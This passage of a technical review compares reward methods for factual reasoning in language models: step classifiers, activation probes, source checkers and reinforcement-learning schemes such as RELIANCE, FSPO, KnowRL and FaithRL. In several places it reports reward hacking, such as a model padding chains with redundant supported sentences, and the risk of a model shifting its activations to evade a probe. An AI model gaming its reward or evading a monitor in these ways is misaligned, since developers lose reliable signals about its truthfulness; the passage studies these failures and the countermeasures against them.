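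| Llama 3.2, 1B | 52.4% / 49.9% | 30.2% / 47.8% | 94.9% / 88.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 43.4% / 54.8% | 41.2% / 53.9% | 97.2% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20.7% / 48.2% | 44.6% / 51.6% | 93.3% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 75.5% / 49.3% | 19.8% / 50.3% | 95.0% / 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 58.3% / 59.5% | 60.5% / 53.6% | 96.5% / 93.1% |

Jiao and colleagues name 60.5% as the best accuracy without fine-tuning, although their table shows 75.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a direct prompt. That model scored higher because it answered "False" 85% of the time on a mostly false test set, and its balanced accuracy was no better than chance. Among the models without fine-tuning, only the 7-billion-parameter one did much better than chance.

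Fine-tuning therefore taught these models to do something they could not do when prompted, whether that was checking facts or noticing swaps. The results also support the cost argument, since a model with 3 billion parameters did as well as one with 7 billion. However, the comparison did not include large models. A well-prompted frontier model might have done well on the same test, but it would have cost more per verdict.

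### From verdicts to a reward

The classifier was trained on whole chains, but RELIANCE uses it on single steps. A program splits each chain at "First,", "Next,", "Finally,", "Wait," or a blank line. The classifier then receives the question and one step at a time.

A model might answer the earlier Nobel question by writing: "First, Einstein won the prize for 1921. Next, the prize for 1922 went to Max Planck. Wait, Planck's was the prize for 1918, so it was Niels Bohr." The program cuts this into three steps. An accurate classifier would accept the first and last and reject the second, for a score of two thirds. The mistake still lowers the score even though the model corrects it. The last step is also hard to judge alone, because the classifier has to work out from the question what "it" refers to. The test chains behind the 97.2% accuracy didn't pose this problem, because the classifier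 received each one whole.

For a question *q*, the factual reward is the share of steps that the classifier accepts, counting only steps of acceptable length:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{valid}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{valid}}} \mathbb{1}\left[P(t \mid q) > \tau\right]$$

P(t | q) is the classifier's probability that step *t* is correct, and τ is the threshold for accepting it. Each term in the sum is 1 if the probability exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. T_valid is the set of steps whose token counts fall between a minimum and a maximum. If T_valid is empty, the reward is zero.

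Suppose the length limits are 10 and 200 tokens and the threshold is 0.5. A chain has six steps, but one is three tokens long and another is 400, so four remain. If the classifier gives these four probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, it accepts three and the reward is 0.75. The step at 0.55 counts as much as the one at 0.95.

Jiao and colleagues set the length limits so that a model can't inflate its score with trivially short steps. But under these limits, a false claim in the 400-token step doesn't lower the score. And because the reward is the share of true steps, a chain of one true step scores as high as a chain of ten.

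A chain could also earn the full factual reward with true statements that have nothing to do with the question, such as where Einstein was born. Three further rewards push the model towards complete and usable responses:

| Reward | Condition | If met | If not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The final answer is close enough in meaning to a reference answer | Positive | Negative |
| Format | The response has exactly one reasoning section and then exactly one marked answer | +α | −β |
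| Length | The whole response falls between a minimum and a maximum number of tokens | +γ | −η |

The Greek letters are positive constants. To measure similarity, a separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \text{sim}\left(E(S), E(S^*)\right)$$

*S* is the model's answer, *S*\* is the reference and *E* is the embedding. Comparing embeddings accepts both "Bohr won it" and "Niels Bohr", while an exact match would not accept both. It is also a looser test of correctness, because a wrong answer on the same subject can have a similar embedding.

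The classifier depends on having the reasoning separated from the answer, which the format reward makes possible. All four rewards feed into GRPO. Jiao and colleagues chose GRPO because they think it is easier to compare the accuracy of several chains than to grade one alone.

### Scores and gains

The team first used the classifier to evaluate ten models. These were the models of early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken. Each wrote chains at seven temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, where a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. The score is the share of steps that the classifier accepted:

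| Model | Steps accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.00% |
| o1 | 82.57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 81.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 76.85% |
| o1-mini | 74.05% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled, then GRPO on mathematics | 73.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.06% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.01% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | 42.24% |

A distilled model is a small model trained on the output of a larger one. Jiao and colleagues conclude that even the leading models often make factual errors while reasoning, though these figures also reflect the classifier's own mistakes. The scores cover only reasoning that a user can see. OpenAI did not show users o1's raw chain of thought, so the 82.57% can't cover everything o1 wrote before answering.

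Surprisingly, a half-billion-parameter model beat QwQ-32B, which is 64 times its size. The team infers that specialised training can matter more than scale. But that training was on mathematics, and is unlikely to have taught the model much about the people and places in Wikipedia. The 31-point gap between the two half-billion-parameter models suggests that the score also depends on something other than knowledge, perhaps how orderly the chains are.

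Most models scored lower at higher temperatures. The distilled half-billion-parameter model fell from 59.1% at the lowest temperature to 24.6% at the highest, while o1 fell only from 84.3% to 80.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, scoring lowest (76.5%) at a temperature of 0.3 and highest (83.8%) at 0.6.

For the reinforcement learning, the team used DeepSeek to write 6,000 more reasoning samples from the Wikipedia data and GPT-4o to judge and select them. They trained four small models and tested them on 100 held-out samples. The weakest model, the distilled Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved the most, with its accepted share rising from 42.2% to 92.1%. The version with mathematical training rose from 73.6% to 87.5%. The distilled DeepSeek models rose from 68.5% to 82.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 71.4% to 80.2% at 7 billion.

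The 49.9-point rise depends partly on the averaging method. The plain mean of that model's seven temperature scores rose from 49.0% before training to 92.0% after it, a gain of 43 points. The gain was 33 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 66 at 1.0, so much of the improvement came from repairing chains that had degraded at high temperatures.

Jiao and colleagues see the result as evidence that small models could replace much larger ones where reliable reasoning matters. By their measure, the smallest model finished nine points above the best commercial one, but the classifier that measured the gain also supplied the reward. According to an ablation, most of the gain came from that reward.

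They also report that training made the models more consistent, citing a fall in the variance of their scores. For three of the four models, the variance adds no information beyond the score itself. Each verdict is either 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of 1s. When *p* is 0.921, the variance is 0.073, which is the published figure, so the variance had to fall as the score rose. The spread of scores across temperatures is better evidence of consistency. For the distilled half-billion-parameter model, that spread fell from 36 points before training to less than two points after it.

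Rewarding factual steps could have damaged other abilities, so the team tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. Its score rose from 82.42% to 83.16% on Math-500 and from 26.53% to 26.67% on AIME 2024. AIME has only 30 competition problems, so the second gain is a small fraction of one problem. Scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming) changed by at most 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the training did little harm, but it doesn't show that more factual steps lead to better answers, because mathematics and programming problems contain few of the names and dates that the classifier learned to check.

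Finally, Jiao and colleagues compared the activations of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which are the numbers it computes internally at each layer. After training, the activations for consecutive steps were closer together, with an average distance of 201.5 in the last layer instead of 233.0. The researchers interpret this as more coherent reasoning, but they did not test whether closer steps are more often true.

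### Classifiers that read activations

A classifier can also take a model's activations as input instead of text. A small classifier of this kind is called a *probe*. The central finding of *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Chen, Hu and Hong, is that a model's activations reflect whether its intermediate steps are true as it writes them. If so, a probe could judge the steps from those activations, and a developer may not need a separate model to reread the chain.

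Obeso and colleagues built such probes for long answers. For training data, they collected natural errors rather than editing facts. They gave models more than 20,000 prompts about specialist topics, famous people, publications and court cases, which tend to produce many checkable details. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The team counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

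A linear probe gives each token *i* a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here **h**_i is the vector of activations for that token at a layer 95% of the way through the model. Training sets the weights **w** and the offset *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so its probe has only 8,193 learned parameters. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation.

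An entity often spans several tokens, and only one of them may be wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final digits. The team therefore scores an entity by the highest probability of error among its tokens. Training starts with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest-scoring token in each entity, so the classifier learns to give at least one token in a false entity a high score and every token in a true entity a low score.

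The team also trained a version with LoRA adapters in the earlier layers. This changes the model itself, so they added a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. For comparison, they used *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. The results for Llama-3.3-70B are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen true item:

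| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors the LoRA probe catches at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The MATH result matters most for reasoning chains. Those solutions contain few entities, and the probes weren't trained on mathematics, yet they still distinguished right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes detect a broader signal of correctness. That signal could be something like the model's uncertainty, which would help find weak chains but be less useful for identifying the false fact. The team scored each MATH solution as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the probes can find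 the wrong step.

A probe with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes in practice. Suppose an answer set contains 1,000 entities, 100 of them hallucinated. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the LoRA probe would catch 72 of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 true entities. Obeso and colleagues made a model decline to answer whenever the probe's score got too high. Reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

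Errors in the labels limit these results. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. The team also inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling process caught 729 of 904 but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Web-checked labels are probably wrong more often than labels from entity substitution, but they cover errors that models actually make.

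Some natural errors don't fit the entity format either. In the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity, the person, prize and theory are all real, and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, although their labelling process sometimes marks a whole phrase when no single entity is wrong.

Probes also work on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, so developers can reuse one expensive set of labels. Probes in larger models did better, and all probes detected errors more easily in the output of smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state facts that a small detector hasn't learned. A 3-billion-parameter classifier scoring o1 has the same problem.

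### Activation probes as a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a model in *Features as Rewards*. They argue that a strong language model with web search can check claims well but is too expensive to run on every response during reinforcement learning. If it labels a limited set of examples, a probe can learn to predict its verdicts and supply the reward from then on. Developers use evidence to make the labels, but the trained probe judges claims without looking anything up.

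The team worked with Gemma-3-12B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels. They trained four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When that estimate is high enough, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings of how readable and relevant the reply is:

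$$R = R_{\text{legible}} \times R_{\text{substantive}} \times R_{\text{probe}}$$

The original Gemma model supplies the two ratings. Because the terms are multiplied, a reply that scores zero on any of them gets no reward. RELIANCE gives separate rewards for facts, format and length, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model could come to rely on retractions alone. To prevent this, the team set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions and adjusted a penalty during training to keep the model near that ratio.

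The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training the model accounts for only part of this. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in its ordinary answers | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the hallucinations they address | 13 |

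The 58% also depends on generating 32 replies to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. The 10% is the closest equivalent to the gains in RELIANCE, since it compares ordinary answers before and after training. It is far smaller than the gains of 9 to 50 percentage points that Jiao and colleagues report, but it comes from a stricter test, because the probes supplied the reward while Gemini measured the result by checking claims on the web. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so any systematic errors in its judgements could affect both the reward and the result.

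The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores stayed within one point of the original's, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The detectors missed many hallucinations in use. The probe for hallucinated claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, but with corrections placed in the text it caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the hallucinations it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

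Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 updates, while the probes cost about $3,818. The team also had the original Gemma model write 256 replies to each hallucination. Choosing the best reply with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than having Gemma grade its own replies from 1 to 10. This supports the idea that a model's activations can hold information about truth that is missing from its written judgements.

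Training against a probe creates a risk that RELIANCE doesn't have. The model being trained could change its activations so that the probe no longer detects false text, without changing the text. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes each reply afresh. The trained model can then affect its reward only through the words it writes. After 360 updates, selecting replies with the probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's. The team therefore found no sign of evasion, but they warn that more training could change that.

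## The case for checking each step against a source

Closed-book classifiers and probes depend on facts stored in a model's weights, which may not reliably include obscure details such as the year a minor poet died. A developer can instead give the classifier a passage that states the fact. The classifier then only has to compare the claim with the passage, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the passage themselves. If the fact changes, the developer can replace the passage without changing the classifier.

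A model's reasoning still needs to be checked when the model has been given the source. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues report that language models often add unsupported details or contradict the source even when they have relevant passages.

### From a step to a verdict

A model's reasoning might include the step "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921, for the theory of relativity." A checker first splits this step into two claims, that Einstein won the 1921 prize and that he won it for relativity. A search program can then turn each claim and every passage in an encyclopedia into embeddings and return the closest matches. If it finds a sentence that credits the 1921 prize mainly to Einstein's law of the photoelectric effect, the classifier compares each claim with that sentence, accepts the first and rejects the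 second.

The checker has to rewrite some steps before it can compare them with a source. For example, "The year after, it went to Bohr" is unclear without the previous step, so the checker expands it to "The Nobel Prize in Physics for 1922 went to Niels Bohr."

Splitting and rewriting claims both require extra calls to a language model, and *MiniCheck* found little benefit from either. Splitting claims into single facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered that of the best MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3%, and it required two to four times as many checks. Rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not change GPT-4's accuracy. However, every claim in these tests came with its passage. A search program that has to find the passage can do very little with a claim like "it went to Bohr", and the paper still recommends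 rewriting when a search is needed.

The number of checks also grows quickly. *MiniCheck* cites a set of model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, each with 26 to 41 individual facts. Checking each fact against five passages takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

### Training a small model to compare texts

FactCC's developers edited the claim, but *MiniCheck* mostly keeps the claim fixed and changes the document. VitaminC also changes the document, using text written by Wikipedia's editors, whereas *MiniCheck* uses GPT-4 to write the documents.

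Suppose the starting claim is "Niels Bohr, a Dane, won the physics prize for 1922." The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, here Bohr's nationality and his prize.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which imply it only in combination. For the prize, they could be "Bohr won the year after Einstein" and "Einstein's prize was the one for 1921."
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all of these sentences. This passage supports the claim.
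4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence left out, for example the one that dates Einstein's prize. If a further check confirms that the remaining material doesn't imply the missing fact, this passage doesn't support the claim.
5. The program pairs both passages with shorter claims. "Bohr was a Dane" has support in both, while "Bohr won the physics prize for 1922" has support only in the first.

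The same claim appears with both labels, as in VitaminC, and here the same passage does too. The classifier also has to combine sentences to judge the claim about the prize correctly. A companion procedure starts from real documents to make the passages less artificial. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and a program deletes the document's sentences one at a time, relabelling the summary after each deletion.

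Each procedure produced about 7,000 training examples. A model of 770 million parameters, trained on these and 21,000 examples from ANLI, a general dataset on whether one text follows from another, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the small model. Trained without the synthetic examples, the small model scored 59.9%.

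In one control experiment, the team had GPT-4 inject errors into summary sentences and trained a classifier on the result. This classifier did worse than chance on held-out examples from the five-step procedure. The test favours classifiers trained on similar data, so it doesn't show that injected errors are useless, but it does suggest that a model learns little from them about combining evidence. On 80 examples that three of the researchers labelled by hand, the five-step procedure's automatic labels were right about 79% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for a single human annotator.

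Two of the reward methods below depend on HHEM-2.1, a model from the search company Vectara. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, it returns a score from 0 (very likely a hallucination) to 1 (very consistent with the source). On a consumer graphics card, it takes 0.6 seconds to judge a source of 4,096 tokens, while one GPT-4-based method can take 35 seconds. The open version has only about 110 million parameters, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. Vectara says it trained the first HHEM on general entailment data and then on FEVER, VitaminC and a set of paraphrases, so edited evidence helped to train this family of models too.

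ThinknCheck, the one-billion-parameter model that writes a rationale before its verdict, takes a different approach. Rao and colleagues started from 30,400 human-labelled claims and had GPT-4o-mini write a short explanation and a verdict for each. They dropped the 21% or so where the verdict disagreed with the human label, which probably removed many of the hard cases. They then trained a compressed version of Gemma 3 to produce both the explanation and the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact:

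| Classifier | Parameters | Writes a rationale | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (2024) | 770 million | No | 74.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | No | 77.4% |
| Gemma 3, not fine-tuned | 1 billion | No | 55.7% |
| ThinknCheck without the rationale | 1 billion | No | 57.5% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | Yes | 78.1% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 1 billion | Yes | 79.2% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the rest, because LLM-AggreFact's developers added a dataset to the benchmark when they launched *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Bespoke Labs, which trained MiniCheck-7B, reports that HHEM-2.1 scores 71.8%, lower than either MiniCheck model. Vectara has since released a commercial successor, HHEM-2.3, and reports in *Hallucination Detection* that it improves significantly on the open HHEM-2.1.

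ThinknCheck's 0.7-point lead over MiniCheck-7B is less impressive than it looks, because ThinknCheck was trained on claims from the benchmark's own development set. Its drop to 57.5% without the rationale is also hard to interpret. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model reached 74.7% without a rationale, so small classifiers don't generally need one. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone barely improved ThinknCheck's base model, possibly because of the training set-up. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. ThinknCheck without the rationale scored 21.7%, far below guessing, which also suggests that something besides missing reasoning went wrong.

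The rationale helps only if the model has learned to write a good one. Asking the untrained Gemma model to reason first lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. Verdicts were most accurate when rationales were of medium length. When they were very short, the model tended to accept any claim that reused the document's wording, and when they were very long, it tended to reject supported claims.

### Rewarding supported sentences

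FSPO uses HHEM-2.1 to reward individual sentences in a model's reasoning chain. Li and Ng introduced it in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), which has also appeared under the title *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. Each training question comes with the Wikipedia passages that answer it. A sentence earns 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with remarks such as "Wait". HHEM-2.1 returns a single score, so whether a sentence counts as contradicted or unmentioned presumably depends on where the developer sets the cut-offs.

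The reward for a response is the average over its sentences, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. GRPO turns this into an advantage *A* for the whole response, and FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. Li and Ng list the cases separately, but they reduce to

$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if the passages support the sentence} \\ -|A| & \text{if they contradict it} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

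In the earlier GRPO example, the half-false response had an advantage of +1.73. FSPO would keep +1.73 for its true step and give the false one −1.73. A drawback of the formula is that it reinforces a supported sentence whether or not the sentence helps answer the question, even in a response that did badly overall.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, the model picks which of two answers is factual, so the original 48.0% is about what guessing would give, and some of the gain may come from learning to do the task at all. The comparison with GRPO on the same data is a better test of the method. Throughout training, FSPO outperformed both GRPO with only the answer reward and GRPO with the factual reward averaged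 over the response. Increasing the number of factual questions to 4,000 or 8,000 gave mediocre results on HaluEval-QA, and 8,000 also lowered the mathematics score.

Ren and colleagues check smaller units in KnowRL. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into single facts and checks each one against the passages that a search program retrieves for it. The factual reward is the share of facts with support, or zero if the chain contains no facts. A correct answer adds 2, a refusal to answer adds 1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. A correctly formatted response adds another 1. The possible totals show how little the facts count:

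| Final answer | All facts supported | No facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 |
| Refusal | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |

KnowRL gives the same reward to a correct answer that follows completely unsupported reasoning as to a refusal that follows fully supported reasoning. It therefore weakens the incentive to fabricate steps in reaching a correct answer but doesn't remove it.

The headline result is a fall in wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.0% to 57.7%, for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The test had only 300 questions, so the published percentages convert exactly into counts:

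| Reward used in training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5 | 61 | 234 |
| Format | 6 | 72 | 222 |
| Format and facts | 6 | 52 | 242 |
| Format and answer | 6 | 112 | 182 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 5 | 122 | 173 |

The model got five questions right both before and after training, while 61 wrong answers became refusals. That is an improvement, since a refusal misleads nobody, but the factual reward seems to have contributed little to it. Adding that reward to the format reward produced 20 more wrong answers. Adding it to the format and answer rewards produced nine fewer, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 questions. On the Chinese version of the test, the same addition raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

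Ren and colleagues report a different benefit. With only the format and factual rewards, the model had its best scores on GPQA (47.5%, up from 40.9%) and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 (40%, up from 30%). With the full combination of rewards, the GPQA gain was lost and the score ended at 36.9%. The share of supported facts in the chains also rose during training, but the model was being rewarded for exactly that.

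### Restarting from the last supported step

Neither method measured how often a chain contains no unsupported statements. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for small models that answer questions about a supplied passage. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, judged every sentence, ignoring transitions that state no facts.

On questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave supported answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were supported in every sentence. That standard is strict for long chains. Even in chains that led to correct answers, 21% of sentences were unsupported, and at that rate a 12-sentence chain would pass only 6% of the time if failures were independent. Many of the unsupported sentences may not matter to the answer, so the researchers also traced the sentences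 that did. They removed one sentence at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least predictable, then repeated the search backwards from that sentence. In 39.1% of chains, every sentence traced this way was supported, still far below the 67.4% for answers.

To test whether such sentences do harm, the team took cases where the original answer had been correct and used GPT-5.2 to write new questions based on those sentences. The small model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions. This rate overstates the danger, because the team generated five questions per case and kept the one that caused the most errors. The result still shows that a false step behind a right answer can reflect a misreading that leads to wrong answers elsewhere.

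Ordinary GRPO training, which rewarded only the answer, raised the share of supported answers but lowered the share of fully supported chains. Li and Ng had suspected this effect in released models, and here the researchers saw it develop within a single training run.

Their own method, FaithRL, responds in two ways. When HHEM-2.1 finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the chain just before it and has the model continue from there. Suppose the model writes "The 1921 prize went to Einstein. The 1922 prize went to Max Planck." The program keeps the first sentence and generates a new continuation, perhaps with Bohr in the second. GRPO then compares two responses that are identical up to the point of the error. If *R* is the original's reward and *R′* the new one's, then

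$$\text{shared part: } \frac{R + R'}{2}, \qquad \text{original ending: } -\frac{R' - R}{2}, \qquad \text{new ending: } +\frac{R' - R}{2}$$

The first expression is the average reward for the shared beginning, and the other two are each ending's difference from that average. With rewards of −1 and 1, the beginning gets 0, the Planck ending gets −1 and the Bohr ending gets +1, so only the part that went wrong is penalized. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new continuation earned a higher reward than the original 83% of the time.

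FaithRL also rewards sentences directly. A sentence gets 1 if it is supported and the final answer is right, and −1 otherwise. To compute advantages, FaithRL subtracts the group's average reward per token but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences between responses stay small.

With these rewards, the model learned to fill its chains with sentences that were supported but added nothing. Asked which of two films, *Wild City* and *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier, it repeatedly wrote, in slightly different words, that Ringo Lam directed the first and Henri Colpi the second. Nearly every sentence would have earned the full reward, even though the chain mentioned the relevant dates only once and never compared them.

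The remedy is an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, an embedding model finds the most similar earlier sentence, called the anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the current sentence is supported, the program treats it as redundant and subtracts 0.2 from its reward for each time the chain has returned to that anchor. The first restatement earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and later ones nothing. A separate penalty applies to chains that repeat the same strings of words.

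The anchor rule keeps a long chain from accumulating penalties just because its sentences share a topic. But a chain can get around the penalty if each restatement is closest to the one just before it, because the anchor then changes every time, the count starts again, and each restatement still earns 0.8. The penalty also doesn't apply to a supported sentence that is new but irrelevant, such as one giving the running time of *Wild City*.

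The results below are averages over five sets of questions. The first number in each cell is the share of answers that the passage supports, and the second is accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer:

| Model | Original | GRPO, answer reward only | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
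| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL has the best average in every row, though support for the Qwen3 models' answers improved by only one or two points. FSPO hardly changed those two models, a much weaker result than Li and Ng reported. But here the models could read the passages, which should leave fewer errors to correct. The GRPO baseline for the distilled model is suspicious because a reward for correct answers shouldn't lower accuracy by six points.

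The best evidence for FaithRL is that it reduced the share of unsupported sentences in the distilled model's reasoning. The share fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in chains that led to correct answers, and from 40.6% to 13.9% in chains that led to incorrect ones. Qwen3-32B classified the sentences, while HHEM-2.1 supplied the reward, so the gain doesn't come only from satisfying the reward classifier, as it could in RELIANCE.

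Removing one component at a time from the distilled model's training shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Supported answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Without the information-gain penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| Without restarts | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| Original model | 66.2 | 44.9 |

Without restarts, sentence rewards made the model more accurate but raised the share of supported answers only one point above the original model's, so the verdicts were most useful for deciding where to restart. The information-gain penalty had a modest effect on average, though removing it lowered the share of supported answers on TriviaQA by 4.5 points.

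Checking each step doesn't always slow training. For Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL took 29.3 GPU-hours and ordinary GRPO took 35.6, mainly because FaithRL generated about an eighth as many tokens per sample. For the distilled model, FaithRL took longer, at 32.9 GPU-hours compared with 23.5 for GRPO. The drop in tokens might mean that training against a factual reward makes models leave things out, a problem better documented for long answers.

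### What a passage cannot settle

Finding the right passages is the hardest part of the procedure. FSPO and FaithRL avoid it because their training questions come with those passages, but in other settings a search program often has to find them. If the program finds a suitable passage for 90% of true steps, and the classifier accepts 90% of those steps, only 81% of true steps pass. If the errors were independent, a chain of ten true steps would then pass without a rejection about 12% of the time. A method that restarts at the first rejection would interrupt most correct chains.

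Retrieving more passages reduces this problem but gives the classifier more chances to accept a false claim. Under *MiniCheck*'s rule, a claim passes if any one passage supports it. If the classifier wrongly accepts a false claim 5% of the time on one passage, it will do so up to 23% of the time on five. The rule also rejects a true claim that follows only from two passages together.

Even a correct verdict shows only whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Vectara illustrates HHEM-2.1 with a passage about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't mention who made it. A summary of the passage says that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. HHEM-2.1 gives the summary a score of 0.26, and Vectara calls the added credits a hallucination. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but he wrote it alone, so one credit is true and the other is false, and the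 passage doesn't contain the information needed to tell which. A reward based on the score would discourage both claims and teach the model not to use correct knowledge that the passage omits.

The opposite failure occurs when the source passage is wrong or out of date, as with the old Prius sales figure in VitaminC. Outdated facts in a closed-book classifier's weights cause the same problem.

Many steps, such as "Let me compare the two dates", are neither true nor false, so there is no source to check them against. FSPO gives such a sentence a neutral score, but FaithRL's reward has no neutral value, so the sentence gets −1 unless HHEM-2.1 accepts it. This may be one reason FaithRL's chains became so short. Two checkers also did little better than guessing, which would give 50%, on claims that require arithmetic from the document. ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time and MiniCheck-7B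 51.3%. Extra training on scientific and arithmetic claims raised ThinknCheck's accuracy only to 61.0%.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) objects that such methods depend largely on external knowledge and explain little about how hallucinations arise over several steps of reasoning. For example, checking the earlier chain that put Einstein's death in 1965 against a biography would reveal the wrong date but not the faulty addition that produced it.

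## The case for rewarding answers, abstention and consistency instead

A step classifier makes mistakes whether or not it has a source to check against, and it has many chances to make them in a long chain of reasoning. Comparing a final answer with a reference takes only one verdict, and usually an easier one. Critics of step classifiers therefore propose rewarding the model for correct answers, for its willingness to decline a question, or for agreement between its own attempts.

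### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

An ordinary outcome reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, separate the two:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

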